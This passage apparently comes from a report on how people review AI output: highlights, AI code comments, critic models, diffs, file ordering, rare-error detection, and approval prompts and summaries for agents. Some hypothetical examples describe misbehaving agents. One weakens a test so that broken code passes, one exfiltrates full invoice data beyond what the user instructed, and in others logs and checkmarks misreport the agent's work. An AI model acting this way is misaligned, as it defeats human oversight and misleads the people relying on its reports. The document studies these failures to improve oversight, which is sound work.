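| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
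| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and short explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of marks helped. The explanations brought no further measurable gain, although participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. There is weak evidence that participants opened the documents less often with explanations than with colours alone, perhaps because some read the explanation instead of the source.

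The detector, GPT-5, was unusually accurate. It marked every sentence with an inserted error and only 19 of 501 supported sentences, so the experiment could not test what happens when errors go unmarked. In a follow-up with 20 more answers, the researchers reversed the labels on half of them. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right when the labels were wrong and 90.0% when they were right. Wrong labels may therefore cancel the benefit, but the two halves had different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

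### Highlights for professional translators

Translators are more realistic reviewers because they often correct machine translations for a living. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and missing negations. Six translators used each display, three per language.

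The highlights came from edits by earlier translators, the translation model's own uncertainty, or a separate model trained to detect errors. The last two columns of the table show the number of major errors of all kinds in a sample of the finished work, averaged across translators. The raw machine output had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch. The Dutch figures are sums over the study's error categories.

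| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier translators | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Translators corrected more of the planted errors with any kind of highlight than with none. But they left 40% uncorrected even when uncertainty highlights covered every planted error. Reviewers may therefore fail to recognise an error that is pointed out to them, or fail to act on it.

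The counts of all major errors are much less encouraging. In Italian, more errors remained with either kind of automatic highlight than with no highlights. In Dutch, translators did worst with the highlights based on human edits. Only three translators used each display in each language, so one careless person could change the ranking, but the table gives little evidence that the success with planted errors extended to the machine's own mistakes.

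Sarti and colleagues also measured how much translators changed text that was not highlighted. On social media posts, Dutch translators who worked with the trained detector changed 8% of the unhighlighted text, while those who saw no highlights changed 17% of the same text, which is consistent with highlights narrowing attention. But Italian translators changed more of the unhighlighted text when they worked with the detector (18%) than when they saw no highlights (6%). The researchers suggest that culture may play a part, though differences between a few individuals could also explain the contrast.

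The trained detector failed to highlight three of the planted errors in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights corrected 36% of these errors on average, and translators without highlights corrected 39%, so there is little sign that those with highlights neglected the errors it missed.

Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but their results on the planted errors did not match this. People in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues preferred explanations that brought no measurable gain. In either study, a survey of users would have been a poor way to choose between displays.

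### AI comments on code

A comment can describe a suspected problem as well as mark its place. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such comments affect code review. They planted 48 issues, ranging from logic bugs to misleading documentation, in small Java and Python programs. They asked each of 29 developers to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a GPT-4 review, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as the AI's work. Not everyone finished all three reviews, and the analysis covered 72 in total.

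| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviews | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% | 484 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4 review | 50% | 371 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the lines it had commented on. They found no more of the planted issues than when they worked without it, so its list seems to have replaced much of their own search.

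Suppose a developer finds 50% of all the issues alone and then reads an AI's list that contains 42% of all the issues. If the two sets overlap only by chance, the developer ends up with 71%. The true figure would probably be lower, because issues that are easy for a person to find are often easy for a model too. Still, the example shows why Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers see the AI's comments only after finishing their own review, although the experiment did not test that order.

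Developers who started their reviews from GPT-4's list reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but two outside developers rated the model's additional issues as less serious than the planted ones. Starting from the list did not save time, even when the list was complete, because developers still had to understand and check each comment. The differences in time could be due to chance.

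With only 24 reviews per condition, the result for planted issues is so imprecise that GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding one. Newer models would probably list more of the serious issues than GPT-4 did.

Human and AI reviewers can notice very different issues. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to review code from 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. The model raised about 2.4 times as many issues as the people did, but found only 10% of the issues the people had raised. In a sample of its other comments, about 40% were meaningful. A reviewer who worked only through this model's list would therefore miss most of what human reviewers usually ask for.

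Giving reviewers the same list of AI comments may also make their judgements more alike. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a scientific paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper is weak evidence, but reviewers who share AI comments may not be independent checks on each other.

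### Models trained to criticise

OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find faults in AI-written code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training made the model more likely to produce critiques they would rank highly.

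The critic caught more inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. But the critic also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one, so making critiques longer is like lowering a reviewer's criterion. The researchers could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would help human raters most.

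An invented bug wastes the reviewer's time and can lead them to "fix" code that was correct. When contractors started from the critic's comments, their critiques had fewer invented or trivial problems than the critic's own, and were more complete than those of contractors working alone. But the contractors mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments and seldom added new ones. Like Tufano's developers, they did more to filter the AI's list than to search for other bugs, and the teams of contractor and critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone.

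McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of these answers. The critic probably found real errors that the first rater had missed, but a persuasive critique could also lower the rating of a good answer. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

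These contractors were typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's code at the time, and the researchers expected that some people could beat the critic. Expert reviewers might find more bugs themselves and dismiss invented ones faster. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalyses earlier, more optimistic work on helping people supervise AI and concludes that part of the success probably came from people knowing things the models did not. The experts' advantage may therefore not last, because reviewers have less of this knowledge to contribute as models learn more.

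### Whether better tools solve the problem

Suppose the tool in the invented example improves and flags 95 of the 100 wrong outputs, along with 145 correct ones. If reviewers behave as before, they catch 76 of the flagged errors and one of the five unflagged errors. They miss four unflagged errors, compared with 32 before. If they come to trust the tool so much that they stop checking unflagged outputs, they miss all five, which is only one more.

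Most of the missed errors are now ones the tool flagged. Reviewers skip a fifth of the flags, so they miss 19 flagged errors. False flags give them a reason to skip, since 145 of the 240 flags point to correct outputs. Reducing false flags might therefore help more than getting the tool to flag the five errors it misses. Ranking the flags could also help. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, people who could check only a limited amount directed their effort better when the tool put the most important places first.

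Although there are only five unflagged errors, they could still matter, especially if they have a common cause. A critic built from the same model as the writer may share its gaps in knowledge and miss the same kind of mistake in every batch.

Training can make this worse, because a model trained on ratings made with the critic's help may make more of the mistakes that the critic never marks. A critic that finds 95% of one model's errors might therefore find a smaller share of the errors in the model trained with its help. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics can introduce consistent biases.

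## Diffs, file order and the size of a change

A diff marks every change to the code, while highlights and AI comments mark only what a tool has flagged as suspicious. Tools such as GitHub show the added and deleted lines in each file with a few unchanged lines around them, so a developer can review a ten-line change to a 2,000-line program without reading all of it. This works well if the mistake is in or near the changed lines, but a change can also break code that the diff doesn't show.

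### A bug outside the diff

In an invented example, a hospital program calculates the daily dose of a painkiller at 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a developer asks an AI agent to make it work in grams. The agent submits this change, where a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign marks an added one:

```diff
 def daily_dose(weight_kg):
-    # Returns milligrams
-    return weight_kg * 60
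+    # Returns grams
+    return weight_kg * 0.06
```

The arithmetic is right, and the comment matches the code. But 40 lines further down the same file is some code that the agent left alone:

```python
DAILY_LIMIT = 4000  # milligrams

def over_limit(weight_kg):
    return daily_dose(weight_kg) > DAILY_LIMIT
```

For a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, the program used to compare 4,200 with 4,000 and warn that the dose was too high. Now it compares 4.2 with 4,000 and gives no warning, and it would give none for a patient of any realistic weight. A reviewer who reads the two functions together can see that the program compares grams with milligrams, but the diff alone doesn't reveal this because the line that is now wrong did not change.

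The agent should have updated the limit as well, but a diff can't show a missing change. If `over_limit` were in a different file, the review page would not list that file. Reviewers of clinical drafts have the same difficulty with omissions.

A test could catch the bug, unless the agent weakens the test. Suppose a test contains the line `assert over_limit(70)`, which requires a warning for a 70-kilogram patient. The test fails after the change, so the agent replaces the line with `assert over_limit(70) is not None`, which any answer satisfies. The diff shows this edit, but the new line still looks like a test, so the reviewer has to work out which mistakes the old line would have caught.

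In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers about reviewing pull requests that change several files. The most common difficulty was understanding how a change affects the rest of the program, which accounted for 836 of the 2,093 difficulties the developers described. Some copy the code into their own editor to trace these connections, although one called this "slow and tedious".

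### Unified and side-by-side views

A unified diff, like the one above, puts old and new lines in one column, while a side-by-side view puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right. The experiments comparing the two layouts give no good reason to prefer either. *Assessing textual source code comparison* (Cossio Chavalier, Sandoval Alcocer and Bergel, 2020) tested how well people assessed code changes with each view and found no significant difference.

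*An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (2023) tracked the eyes of 12 people looking for bugs in GitHub's split and unified views. The unified view seemed to cause less visual strain, but none of the measures differed reliably. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful difference.

*Spotting the Difference* (Lanna, 2009) reported a much larger effect for a different single-column design. In a test, 16 people compared versions of code 60% faster with this design than with a conventional two-column tool, and their answers scored almost 80% higher. But the design also marked changes within a line and used different colours for additions, deletions and modifications, so the single column may not explain the improvement. The test measured how well people identified differences between versions, not whether they recognised a difference as a bug.

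For the dose bug, the number of columns matters less than how much of the file is on the screen. Lanna's design showed the full text with the changes marked in place, so a reviewer who kept reading would have reached `over_limit`, though nothing would have marked it as a problem.

### Edited letters and records

The same kind of error can occur in prose. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to revise a discharge letter to say that the patient should stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The AI updates the treatment plan but not the medication list on the next page, which still gives a daily dose. Tracked changes would show one correct edit, and the doctor might approve it without checking the medication list.

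Prose is harder to check than code in some ways. Software can list every place that uses a function, but it is less reliable at finding every sentence that depends on another. Reviewers also can't run tests on a letter. And if the AI rewrites a whole paragraph for style, the diff marks nearly every word, so an altered dose no longer stands out. But a letter is usually short enough to read in full, unlike a large program.

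A diff could also reveal some errors that a clean draft hides. Clinicians in the emergency department trial, for example, missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A display that showed "MS" crossed out beside "magnesium sulfate" would at least let the doctor see that the AI had made a choice there. This is only a suggestion, since the experiments on diff layouts used code and can't show how well reviewers of letters or patient records would do.

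### Files at the end of the list

Most code-review tools list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name affects how soon a reviewer reaches it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position affects which bugs reviewers find. The researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and randomly assigned each person either this order or one with those two files swapped.

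One bug was in a function that set customer discounts. According to the documentation, membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other bug was in a function that set shipping costs. A missing `break` statement made the program continue from the UK rate into the next rule, which doubled the cost.

| Planted bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
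|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount for level 2 | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, and they fell from 34/22 (about 1.55) to 18/32 (about 0.56). The share of people who found the bug fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of about 41%. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

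For the missing `break`, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug takes less effort to find. A reviewer can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, but finding the discount bug requires comparing the documentation with the code. That is plausible, since people might skip such comparisons as they tire. But the experiment does not establish that position matters for only one of the two kinds of bug. The effects were in the same direction for both bugs, and a rough calculation suggests that the difference in their size could also be due to chance.

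People had the first file on their screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes. After seeing the bugs, 73% said that position had not influenced whether they found the discount bug.

Real reviews show a similar decline in attention. In pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after they controlled for the number of changed lines and whether a file was a test. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found the same pattern in IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial project. Test files often come late in alphabetical order, so a reviewer may reach a weakened test after their attention has faded.

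### Bugs that appear later

If reviewers pay less attention to later files, more bugs should get through in them. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. They counted a review as having probably missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it.

By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th position had a missed bug. The overall correlation between a file's position and its later involvement in a bug fix was very weak, at about 0.02. With so many files, even a tiny difference is statistically reliable.

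The measure is also a poor guide to what reviewers missed. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "crash" in the developers' descriptions, and a manual check suggested this worked well. But they then connected each fix to the review just before it, and the bug might be older than that review or have appeared afterwards. The percentages also seem to cover only files that someone changed again, so they do not mean that more than half of all reviewed files contained a bug.

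Some of the rise could reflect the size of the change rather than the file's position, because a file can be 30th only in a pull request with at least 30 files, while a first file can come from a pull request of any size. The researchers also did not allow for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it, both of which help to predict bugs.

The size of a pull request was more clearly related to how many comments each file received. With each additional file, the odds that a given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten additional files would lower the odds by about 60%.

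Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after the researchers allowed for the size of the pull request. This does not mean that comments are useless, since reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which are also more likely to contain bugs. Comments are also a poor measure of attention, because many concern names or formatting and a reviewer can study a file carefully without writing anything. To find out whether closer attention prevents bugs, researchers would need to vary the attention that similar files receive, as the experiment with the swapped files did.

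### Alternatives to alphabetical order

In the survey of 1,355 developers, only 10.2% of those who gave an opinion called alphabetical order optimal, and 53.9% called it suboptimal. Many wanted tools to group files that depend on each other or let them choose the order. Those who found alphabetical order acceptable mostly valued its predictability.

The survey also reports that 63.9% of developers were concerned or uncertain about missing bugs because of file order, but most of them answered "maybe". Among the 537 developers who followed alphabetical order, 42 said file order had definitely affected their ability to find bugs, and 337 said it might have. These answers are weak evidence either way, because most people in the experiment with swapped files did not think position had affected them.

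Many reviewers already depart from the default alphabetical order. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) examined the order of comments on 23,241 pull requests and found that 44.6% were not alphabetical. Of these, 20.6% went from the largest change to the smallest. In 29% of the non-alphabetical reviews that included both tests and the code they test, reviewers commented on the tests first. Some reviews must match these patterns by chance, since two files can come in only two orders.

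Reviewers who did not follow alphabetical order commented on a larger share of the files. Choosing their own order may have helped them comment on more files, or more thorough reviewers may be more likely to choose one. The records do not show whether these reviewers found more bugs.

The IntelliJ IDEA study gives some support for putting the largest changes first. As Bouraffa and colleagues describe the study, this order brought problematic files to the top better than alphabetical order did. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a default, but the study did not test whether reviewers who used it found more bugs. Any fixed order also has the drawback that some file must come last. Sorting by size would usually put a one-line change to a dose limit near the end.

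There is better evidence for reviewing tests first. Bouraffa and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 93 developers did more than 150 reviews using different strategies. Developers who began with the tests found the same proportion of bugs in the main code and a larger proportion of bugs in the tests. Starting with the tests could be especially useful with AI agents that edit tests to make them pass. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues for *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they gave more priority to inspecting tests when the code was AI-written.

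Grouping related files might make a bug easier to spot when the pull request contains both halves of it. If `over_limit` had been in an unchanged file, grouping would not have helped with the dose bug, because a tool that reorders only the changed files would leave that file out.

### Smaller and separate changes

Splitting a change into parts can also make it easier to review. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. Participants reviewed a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Half received both sets of changes in one pull request, and half received them in two separate ones.

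Splitting the changes did not help reviewers find more bugs or better understand the purpose of the changes, but they reported fewer problems that weren't real. In a combined pull request, a reviewer may mistake part of the reorganisation for an error in the new feature. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in bugs found.

The evidence on size is less consistent. di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes. In the data from 182 open-source projects, however, the rate at which files needed later bug fixes was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with 20 or more.

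Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. That may be true, but small pull requests could also contain more urgent repairs to troublesome files, which are likely to need another repair soon. The project data therefore does not justify aiming for ten files. The 2019 study is better evidence on how well people review because it measured their performance directly.

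The complexity of the code can matter as well as the length of the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Splitting a pull request by file count would not help much if one part still contained all the difficult logic.

### AI-written pull requests in practice

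AI agents make these problems more pressing because they produce more code for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

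| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the shares in the table are measured from the same starting point as the growth in volume, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

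Many of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who spent the same time on each would have had less time per line.

Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had begun reviewing them. They were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. The decline in human review therefore seems to be due more to a shortage of time than to special trust in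 AI.

Human comments also don't always show that someone read the code closely. In open-source projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on the human-written ones. A person may still have read the code closely before giving such an instruction.

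He and colleagues conclude that quality at the company did not suddenly decline with less human review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These measures would miss bugs that took months to appear and damage that didn't require reversing a change.

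By April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. The company's data don't show which explanation is right.

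## Long queues, rare errors and approval prompts

In most experiments on AI review, people check a short list with many mistakes. In the emissions test by Beck and colleagues, for example, four of the last seven figures were wrong. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of outputs a day from an AI that is nearly always right. People tend to be worse at finding mistakes when they are rare.

### The prevalence effect

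People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search simulated X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar studies in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% or higher. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

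A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but reviewers could catch a smaller share of them because they are rarer. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the errors when 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and 40% when only 10 are wrong. The number of missed errors falls from 50 to 4, so people are still much safer with the better AI. But only one error would get through if reviewers still caught 90%, and they have to read all 1,000 outputs to catch six errors.

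This is an inference, because the experiments used letters and X-rays and varied how often targets appeared, not how accurate an AI was. A more accurate AI could also lower the catch rate if its few remaining errors are harder to recognise.

### Reluctance to object and loss of attention

Reviewers who expect few errors may want stronger evidence before they object. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises while d' stays the same, so they miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Reviewers whose attention drifts also miss more errors, but they don't raise fewer false alarms, so their d' falls.

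Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') did not reliably change. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though this may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

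The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI output rarely get such feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting tasks without feedback in which people instead counted more things as targets once real targets became rare.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They asked 60 people to search 1,420 displays for a letter T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. When their minds had wandered, they missed more targets and raised more false alarms. In most of the analyses, mind wandering predicted mistakes well, and taking into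 account how rare the targets were did little to improve the prediction.

The researchers still think rarity probably has some direct effect. Their evidence is also partly correlational, since they could control whether people saw rare or common targets but not whether their minds wandered. If lost attention were the main cause, d' should fall when targets are rare, but the 62 comparisons show little sign of that.

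If reviewers have become too cautious about objecting, asking them to object more readily could help. If they have stopped paying attention, asking them to do so would mostly add false alarms, and a break or a shorter queue might help more.

### Breast screening with and without AI

In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied what happens when cancer is much more common in the queue. They took 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

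Three radiologists shared the readings without knowing how many of the women had cancer. Two of them read each mammogram, and if either saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. At least six weeks later, they read all the mammograms again with an AI's scores and marks. The last two columns are calculated from the study's results.

| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d' | c |
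|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Without AI, the study radiologists were far more willing to recall women than the original radiologists had been. The researchers think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for recall without realising it.

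The fall in d' suggests that something besides prevalence changed. The original radiologists were making decisions about real patients and, unlike the study radiologists, knew about symptoms and past biopsies. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from prevalence.

The AI then made the radiologists less willing to recall women. Its threshold came from ordinary screening, and on its own it flagged 69% of the women with cancer and 4% of the healthy women. With its help, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They also missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed before, a net loss of 23. The average combined time for both readings fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

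The rise in d' suggests that the AI also helped them tell the two groups apart, but practice could have contributed because the AI session always came second. If reviewers move towards an AI's threshold in this way, a developer who changes how readily a tool flags problems may also change how readily people object to items it doesn't flag.

### Test cases hidden in the queue

Airports make threats seem more common by adding false ones. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it are immediately told that it was a test. Airports mainly use the system to train screeners and monitor their performance.

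Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such test cases also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the real displays. The students found 68.0% of the real targets without test cases and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not reliably change. Eye tracking showed that students inspected no more letters with test cases than without them, but looked first at letters resembling the target that was more common in the test cases.

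That pattern limits what test cases can do. In another of the experiments, some students saw test cases for only one of the two letters. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. By analogy, if every test case in a queue of AI drafts contained a wrong dose, reviewers might find more wrong doses but no more missing warnings.

Test cases that look artificial could have a similar problem. If projected guns had unusually sharp edges, screeners could learn to look for sharp edges and score well on the tests without finding more real guns. Becker and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that test cases need to resemble the real targets.

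Results from other studies are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also led to more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

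When errors are very rare, test cases also add a lot of work for each extra error they help reviewers catch. Suppose a team adds 100 test cases to a queue of 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. If the catch rate rises by 7.6 percentage points, as in the experiment with 32 students, reviewers do 100 extra checks and catch less than one more real error. Test cases may be more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers miss.

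### Approving actions one at a time

A software agent can create a long queue of approval prompts from a single task, because it may run for hours and ask permission for many steps. According to Anthropic, such prompts can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

An AI agent might show the user a prompt before each action, a summary at the end, or a full log. Prompts let the user stop a harmful action before it happens, but people get used to accepting them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of the prompts from the company's coding agent, but most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones they approve.

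In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professionals worked on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Of the 116 it allowed, people rejected six, so adding their decisions to the automated check would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

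Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, and it did not report how many safe commands the check or the testers blocked in this experiment. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own files. The fall over the session fits both growing habit and the prevalence effect, since each person saw only one dangerous command.

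Careful code review does not make up for approving an agent's actions without checking them. An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code diff. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risks does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

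### What an approval prompt should show

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user would have to know about the earlier copying to see the problem.

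The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests. Each person used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
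| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence statement for the invoice request was that the file contained raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It included links to the supporting steps and left the user to decide whether the action broke the instructions.

People seem to have been better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones with the consequence statement than with the short description, as calculated d' rises from about 1.3 to 1.8. They were also more willing to refuse. The consequence statement's advantage over the full log is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When unsafe requests depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each of these two displays.

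Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a user would normally see, so users would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests in everyday use. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take almost two hours.

### Summaries and full logs

A user can avoid the interruptions of approval prompts by reviewing the work at the end, but by then it may be too late to undo some actions. The full log takes a long time to read, and a shorter summary may leave out the faulty step.

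*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of this problem, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six noticed. A summary that said "compared annual passes with daily tickets" would be true but would not show that the agent had guessed a price.

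Logs can also be wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged an agent's finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly.

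The third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log, so people could click on an item to go to the relevant step. Twelve new participants used both this display and the ordinary log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary log.

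When they missed an error, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. With so few people, both differences are uncertain. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's account of its work, so they could appear beside requirements it had not met.

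## Designing and testing a review interface

Suppose a team uses an AI to write housing reports for city councils, and reviewers check each report before release. A report has about 40 factual sentences. Across all reports, 2% of these sentences are wrong, so many reports contain no errors. One unusually bad report says the city completed 1,240 homes in 2024, but the council's figure is 1,420 (a substitution). It also says half of them were for social rent, which no source supports (an addition), and leaves out that the 2024 figure is provisional (an omission).

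### Which sentences reach a person

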